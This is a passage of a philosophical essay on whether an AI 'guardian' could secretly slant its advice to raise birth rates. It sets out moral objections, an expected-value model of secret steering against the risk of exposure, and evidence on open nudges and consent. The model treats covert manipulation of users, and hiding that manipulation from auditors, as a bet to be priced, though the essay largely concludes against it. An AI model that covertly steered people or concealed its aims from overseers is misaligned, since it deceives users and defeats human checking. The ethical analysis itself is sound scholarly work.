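This objection holds only if people have good reason to reject the plan. It isn't enough that telling them would spoil it, since that is also true of a surprise party. Imagine that the AI could explain everything to the woman and then make her forget the conversation. If she would tell it to go ahead, it needs secrecy only for practical reasons, but if she would refuse, it is hiding its aim to get around her refusal. Many people would probably refuse, since most Americans in the Pew survey opposed even open encouragement by the government.

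Kantians would accept this objection, and followers of T. M. Scanlon probably would too. Scanlon holds that moral principles are those that nobody could reasonably reject. Eggleston describes the idea behind such views as being able to justify a principle to each person face to face, and Baier's test of trust leads to a similar conclusion. Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit have another reason to object. They think people are unfree whenever someone has unchecked power over them, even a kind master who never uses it. On this view, the woman is unfree even if the AI is gentle, because nothing forces it to serve her interests.

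Consequentialists such as de Lazari-Radek and Singer would reject the objection. Their best reply is that the AI also has to consider people who aren't born yet, who can't speak for themselves and will never live if humanity dies out. They might ask whether the woman could reasonably insist on perfectly balanced advice when so much is at stake. But someone who is never born isn't there to complain. Even if possible people do count, the woman would carry the pregnancy and raise the child, so the AI should at least ask her. It could tell her openly about future generations and let her decide how much they matter to her.

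A plan that fails in this sense is unjust, but humanity might still survive because of it. So the plan defeats itself only if the AI's aim includes acting on people's behalf. A guardian presumably has that aim, because guardians are supposed to answer to the people they protect, but an AI that just wanted as many humans as possible would not.

### The constitutive sense

The constitutive objection is that if humanity survived because an AI had engineered people's wish for children, it would lack the self-direction that made its survival worth securing. This objection holds only if survival is valuable at least partly because people decide for themselves how to live, and if the steering takes away a substantial part of that self-direction.

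Kantians would accept the first of these conditions, because they think that human dignity comes from the ability to reason about what to do and act accordingly. Preference utilitarians could accept part of the objection, since the steering would frustrate people's wish for honest advice even if they never found out. Sidgwick could not, because he thought that only states of consciousness are valuable in themselves, so he would see no loss if undetected steering left everyone just as happy.

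The best reply is that future people may value their lives regardless of why they were born. A woman in 2150 might exist only because an AI steered her great-grandmother to have a child. If she has friends and work she enjoys, she would be unlikely to think her life worthless because of why her great-grandmother wanted a baby. Extinction would also end self-direction completely, so it seems better for humanity to survive with less of it than to die out.

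This is a good answer to the claim that such a survival would be worth nothing, but a weaker one to the claim that it would be worth less. The woman in 2150 can be glad to be alive and still object to the AI steering her too. If births would fall again without the steering, the AI would have to deceive her as it deceived her great-grandmother. She would believe that humanity was continuing because people wanted children, when this was only partly true. Whether to continue may be the most important decision people could make together, and they wouldn't know that the AI was making part of it for them.

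The AI could defend its steering as slight only if nearly all parents would have made the same choice without it, and steering that weak would do almost nothing to prevent extinction. To raise the total fertility rate from 1.4 to 2.1, the AI would have to cause one birth in every three.

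## When is secrecy a worse bet than openness?

A guardian AI that cared only about human survival could ignore the moral objections to secrecy, but it would still have to consider whether secrecy was a better bet than arguing openly for more births. Secret steering might achieve more while it lasted, but if people discovered it, the AI would lose much of the help it needs. A simple model can illustrate this tradeoff, but it can't provide an estimate because nobody knows the true numbers.

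### A simple model

Let g be the extra benefit per year of secret steering over open persuasion, and let h be the chance of exposure in any year, which we can't estimate precisely from past cases. Exposure brings a loss that starts at L a year and fades at a rate r as people forgive or forget. The AI discounts the future at a rate d, so it gives each year slightly less weight than the year before. Both g and L have to be in the same unit, such as births or humanity's chance of survival.

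Together, fading and discounting make each year's loss count for less than the previous year's by a fraction of about d + r. The total loss from exposure is therefore

L + L(1 − d − r) + L(1 − d − r)² + … = L ÷ (d + r).

In each year of secret steering, the AI gains g and takes a chance h of incurring that total. Secrecy pays only if

g > L × h ÷ (d + r).

Adding up all future years gives the same condition. Since the steering lasts until exposure, its expected benefit is g ÷ (h + d). The expected loss is L × h ÷ ((d + r) × (h + d)). Both are divided by (h + d), so it cancels when they are compared.

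Suppose the AI values future years as much as the present (d = 0), the risk of exposure is 5% a year, and the loss fades by 5% a year, halving about every 14 years. The total loss from exposure would then be 20L, so a 5% yearly risk means an expected loss of L each year. The steering must therefore do more good every year (g) than distrust does harm in its first year, when the harm is greatest (L).

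If the yearly risk is only 1% and the loss fades at the same rate, g only has to be more than a fifth of L. In the small protest imagined earlier, the loss of births was twice the gain from steering. Secrecy would then be a good bet at a 1% risk and a bad one at 5%, if we count only births and assume that open persuasion achieved nothing.

The result is very different if trust never returns. Suppose the loss is permanent (r = 0), the risk of exposure is 1% a year, and the AI discounts the future at 0.1% a year, so that harm a century from now has about 90% of the weight of harm today. Exposure then causes a total loss of 1,000 times L, and g must exceed ten times L. If the AI discounted the future at 3% a year, and so hardly cared what happened after a century, g would need to exceed only a third of L. An AI trying to prevent extinction has to care a great deal about the far future, so it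 has more to lose from permanent distrust.

The children an AI helped bring about would be a permanent gain only if its steering also helped bring fertility back to replacement. While fertility stays below replacement, the gain fades. With a total fertility rate of 1.4, a million extra births lead to only about three million extra people over all future time, including the first million.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

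Permanent distrust is an extreme assumption. If the loss faded by 1% a year, halving about every 70 years, g would need to exceed only 0.9 times L, rather than ten times L. The evidence from Peru covers too short a period to show whether the loss is permanent or fading this slowly. But a ban on the AI could make the loss permanent even if people became less distrustful.

The model also assumes that the risk of exposure is known. If it is equally likely to be 2% a year or zero, as in the earlier example, g needs to exceed only 0.9 times L in the permanent case, because there is a 50% chance that the AI can go on steering for as long as humanity lasts. This is the best argument for secrecy in the model. But it depends on a real chance that nobody could ever find the steering, even with auditing methods that don't exist yet, and an AI would have trouble establishing that. If the two equally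 likely rates were 0.1% and 1.9%, g would have to exceed 2.6 times L.

An AI that had already decided in favour of steering might also underestimate the risk. Because the threshold rises in proportion to h, underestimating the risk by a factor of five would lead the AI to set its threshold at a fifth of the correct value. It couldn't ask outsiders to check its figures without revealing its plan.

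### When secrecy would be the better bet

Secrecy is the better bet when the risk is very low. In the permanent case, the yearly risk has to be below one in 1,000 if g equals L, and below one in 10,000 if g is only a tenth of L.

A short programme has a lower total chance of exposure, about 10% over ten years at a 1% yearly risk. But it also brings less benefit, and in the model the two effects cancel out. A short programme is better only if the early years are safer or more useful than later ones, for instance if the AI had to get humanity through a single bad decade before auditors improved their methods. Old conversations could also expose the steering after it stops. Suppose the AI steers for ten years but the 1% yearly risk continues for a century. If the loss fades by 5% a year and there is no discounting, the yearly benefit g would have to exceed about 1.3 times the initial yearly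 loss L, instead of a fifth of it.

Secrecy looks most attractive if no open method works and humanity will otherwise die out. In that case, g is the entire benefit of the steering, not just its advantage over persuasion. The loss of trust from exposure also matters less in the long run, because without the steering, a trusted guardian would be protecting a population that was going to die out anyway. Losing that trust would still mean giving up centuries of protection for everyone alive in the meantime, but that might be worth it if the steering could prevent extinction. The choice then depends on how soon extinction would come and whether open methods really fail.

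### How much time is there?

If the total fertility rate stays constant and few people die young, each generation's size is the one before it multiplied by that rate and divided by 2.1. After k generations, a population of eight billion at a rate of 1.5 would be

8 billion × (1.5 ÷ 2.1)ᵏ.

It falls below one million after about 27 generations, or about 800 years if a generation lasts 30 years. Other rates give very different results.

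| Constant total fertility rate | Each generation compared with the last | Years from eight billion to one million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 48% | about 360 |
| 1.4 | 67% | about 670 |
| 1.5 | 71% | about 800 |
| 1.6 | 76% | about 990 |
| 1.8 | 86% | about 1,750 |

The formula probably makes the decline start too soon, because world fertility is still around 2.2, many people have yet to have children, and people are living longer. If world fertility converges to about 1.5, the formula gives roughly 1.1 billion people in 2200, whereas Gietel-Basten, Lutz and Scherbov project 2.3 to 2.9 billion in *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300*. The formula also ignores differences in fertility between communities. If some communities kept having large families and their children did the same, they would make up a growing share of the population and raise average fertility.

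Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, offers depopulation as a reason we see no aliens. If fertility settles at 1.35, the paper projects that one million people will be left in 2700 and about 10,000 around 3000. Some of its figures are careless, including a claim that world fertility has fallen by 15% a year since 2016, but these dates roughly match the formula.

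Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, expect extinction much sooner, by 2394, or around 2359 if health care and other services collapse for lack of workers. They assumed that the number of children under five per adult aged 15 to 44, which fell by 7.5% between 2019 and 2024, would keep falling by 7.5% every five years indefinitely. They held death rates constant and gave no range of uncertainty. The same method gives a date of 2430 with United Nations data instead of American census figures.

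Nearly all of the difference comes from the assumption of endless decline. If the total fertility rate fell in step with Swanson and Tayman's ratio, it would be below 0.5 within a century and about 0.2 by 2174. Gietel-Basten and colleagues mention sizeable populations with rates of 0.6 to 0.8, so the whole world would have to fall below the lowest of these and keep falling. Swanson and Tayman also projected more than three centuries ahead from five years that included a pandemic. Their projection stays close to one with a constant rate of 1.5 for the first hundred years, but by 2224 it falls to only 17 million people, compared with about 850 million under the simple formula.

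There are good grounds for doubting that fertility will recover. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, found that where the number of children women have over their lifetimes has fallen low, it has not risen again. They think a long period of low fertility is likely. But a rate that stays low is very different from one that keeps falling forever. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023) also report in *Long-term population projections* that few projections go beyond 2100, and that none before theirs had quantified a return to replacement fertility.

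Even if Swanson and Tayman are right, humanity has time to try open methods first. They project that the world's population would fall by only 6% in the first 50 years, leaving 7.6 billion people to persuade. Waiting does have a drawback, because the population would age quickly, with people under 20 falling from 32% of the total to 5% within a century.

The 800 years may also overstate how much time there is. Spears and Geruso (2023), in *With a Whimper*, warn that a much smaller population could be highly vulnerable to a threat that a larger one would survive, so the danger could become serious long before the population falls to a million. But this also counts against secrecy, because a small population facing an epidemic would need a guardian that people believed. The loss from exposure would therefore grow as the population shrank.

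Secret steering of the size estimated earlier would gain very little time. Raising the fertility rate from 1.40 to 1.41 would delay the population's fall to one million, which would otherwise take about 670 years, by about 12 years. A rate of 1.48, based on the more optimistic comparison with Brazilian television, would delay it by about a century. Neither increase would prevent extinction, so secret steering used as a last resort would have to be much stronger, which would make it easier to detect.

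### Nudges that people know about

An AI that encouraged births openly might have nearly as much influence as one that hid its aim. In that case g would be close to zero, and secrecy would be a bad bet at almost any risk of exposure. Researchers have tested a similar possibility with nudges, which change how a choice is presented without forbidding anything or paying people. The best-known kind is the default, an option that takes effect unless people choose another. The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested that nudges "work best in the dark".

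*Warning* (2015), by Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, tested this with imaginary instructions for medical care at the end of life. Participants received a form on which either treatments to prolong life or care to relieve suffering was already ticked. Among people who learned about the defaults only after filling in the form, 46.9% chose comfort over life-prolonging treatment when comfort was the default, and 30.2% when it wasn't, a gap of about 17 points. Among people who knew beforehand, the gap was about 10 points. Openness therefore reduced the nudge's effect by roughly two-fifths.

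When asked about their overall goal for their care, more than three-quarters of participants chose comfort, whichever form they had received. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that these highly educated participants had settled views about the goal, and the default moved them only on details such as dialysis. Deciding whether to have a child is more like choosing the overall goal, so someone content without children might ignore the nudge, whether or not she knew about it.

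Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Nudges*, also analysed 123 randomised trials covering more than 20 million people, along with two large trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination. They found that nudges tended to have less effect on people whose initial motivation was low than on those whose motivation was moderately high. This makes nudging, whether open or secret, a less promising way to prevent contented extinction, because the people who most need persuading are the least motivated.

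Whether openness works doesn't seem to depend on the stakes, at least when they are modest. In a laboratory experiment by Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, a default encouraged participants to give most of a €10 fee towards cutting carbon emissions. Telling them about the default's possible influence, its purpose or both did not significantly weaken its effect, although a working paper called the findings on possible influence "somewhat inconclusive".

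*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications. On average, disclosed nudges changed behaviour more than undisclosed ones did, but that advantage disappeared when the analysis included only studies in which some people received no nudge. Without such a group, researchers can't tell whether the nudge still works or whether the disclosure itself is changing behaviour. An earlier version of the analysis, *‘Fear of the Light’?*, used 19 publications and found almost no difference between the two. It seems safe to conclude that disclosure usually doesn't destroy the effect of a default, but not that it makes defaults stronger.

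The people in these studies may not have understood what the researchers told them. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviews the experiments and finds several in which about half of participants or fewer could correctly answer a simple question about the disclosure. Many of the choices required at most a few minutes of work. The nudge often got people to do the researchers a favour, such as answering extra questions, and the same researchers approved their pay. In one exception, where people could give away part of a 50-cent bonus, disclosure cut the share who did so from 62% to 50%.

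Defaults also make up 88% of the results that Bruns and colleagues combined, and an AI can't make parenthood a default. Defaults work partly because changing them takes effort, and explaining them doesn't reduce that effort, whereas a slanted answer works because people believe it is balanced. That probably explains why openness weakened the effect more in the AI persuasion experiments described earlier, where people who knew the chatbot's aim moved only a fifth to a half as far. If those figures applied to the assistant, g would be between half and four-fifths of the steering's benefit. Even then, if distrust were permanent, secrecy would be the better bet only if L was less than 8% of the yearly benefit.

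The AI could also use methods that depend less on appearing neutral, such as offering to find childcare, comparing parental leave at two employers or reminding a couple about a fertility appointment they keep postponing. This help would be just as useful if the AI said openly that it hopes they will have the child they want.

Telling people in advance may protect the adviser too. Michaelsen found that people generally didn't think less of whoever had nudged them if they knew about it beforehand, but in some studies they did if they found out afterwards. In *Transparent by choice*, Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022) report that people complied more with an online default when whoever set it had volunteered its purpose. An AI might get some credit for volunteering its aim, though having children is a more personal matter than most website settings.

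### The record of open policy

Governments have encouraged births openly for years, with disappointing results. *Pronatalist Pivot* (Atkinson, Montoya and colleagues, 2025), a RAND review, followed China's policies from 2015 to 2025. In 2015 the government announced that every couple could have two children. Some officials worried that births would rebound too fast, but they kept falling. In 2021 the government allowed three children and ended fines for unauthorised births, yet the total fertility rate was about 1.0 in 2023. By March 2025 at least 23 provincial-level regions were paying parents.

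This is weaker evidence against open methods than it looks. Atkinson and colleagues did not measure what any single policy did to births, so the rate might have fallen further without these policies. Much of the policy allowed what the state had punished before. The national subsidy introduced in July 2025 is 3,600 yuan (about $500) a year for each child under three, far less than a child costs. Local schemes varied widely, and most excluded migrants who weren't registered in the area.

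The city of Tianmen offered more generous benefits, worth up to 165,000 yuan (about $23,000) for a third child, and reported 17% more births in 2024. An open guardian AI would aim for a result like this, but births rose across China that year, a Year of the Dragon, which many parents consider lucky. Geruso and Spears also caution that such policies can greatly change yearly births without much changing how many children women have over their lives, since couples may have a planned child sooner to collect the money.

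Atkinson and colleagues conclude that China's government has concentrated too much on changing what people want and too little on housing, childcare and other obstacles. They think many Chinese people already want more children than they have. In the large survey described earlier, Chinese women wanted at least 1.6 children on average, which supports this. If a country could raise its fertility rate from 1.0 to 1.6 by helping people have the children they already want, then by the same arithmetic as before, a fall from eight billion people to one million at the new rate would take about 990 years instead of 360. Nobody has shown how to close the whole gap between the number of children people want and the number they have. But an AI could work on this openly, and if it succeeded, it would delay the decline far longer than it would by slightly slanting its advice.

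Helping people in this way wouldn't bring fertility back to 2.1, and it wouldn't lead people who are content with few or no children to have more. The AI would have to rely on argument to change their minds. If they remained unconvinced, steering them secretly would just bypass their answer.

Trying openness first makes it riskier for an AI to turn to secrecy later, because once it has announced that it wants more births, auditors know what to look for. But starting in secret limits its later options more. If open persuasion fails, people will still listen to the next proposal, whereas an AI that has been caught steering them will find it much harder to persuade them to have children, even with honest arguments.

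### Consent in advance

People sometimes agree to influence that they won't notice or welcome when it happens. Save More Tomorrow, an American pension programme, let workers commit in advance to saving more whenever their pay rose. Someone who writes instructions for her medical care also makes decisions for a time when she may be unable to express her wishes.

A guardian AI could offer something similar. A woman of 28 who wants children one day, but knows that she puts things off, might ask the assistant to encourage her occasionally without announcing it each time. She would know its aim and could cancel whenever she liked. If a newspaper then reported that the assistant had been encouraging her to have children, she would be reading about something she had requested. In the model, consent makes L small, whatever the risk of exposure.

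Asking users whether they want to be encouraged to have children would make the AI easier to check. Users who declined should get the same answers as they would from a fair assistant, and an auditor could pose as one of them to test this. Consent would have to be a separate choice, since hardly anyone would count a sentence buried in the terms of service as agreement to such encouragement.

Asking for consent would reach people who already want a child, among whom nudges probably work best. It would not reach people who are content without children, whose contentment the AI treats as a problem, because they have little reason to sign up. A parliament could try to consent for them by authorising secret encouragement for everyone, much as it authorises an intelligence service, but a majority vote wouldn't show that the woman in the running example had agreed.

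This gets harder over time, because steering that had to last for centuries would mostly affect people born after the vote. Constitutions bind later generations too, but those generations can read and amend them, whereas they couldn't repeal a programme they didn't know about. Parents can make decisions for small children, but that authority ends when the children grow up, which is also when they start deciding whether to have children themselves.

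In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and that every law should expire after 19 years unless the people then alive renewed it. A guardian AI could follow a similar rule by explaining the programme to each generation and asking for its agreement. Over the 800 years in the earlier calculation, it would have to ask about 27 generations. If each had a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance of them all agreeing would be about 6%. But a generation that refused would have no reason to feel deceived, and could still believe the AI when it warned of an epidemic.
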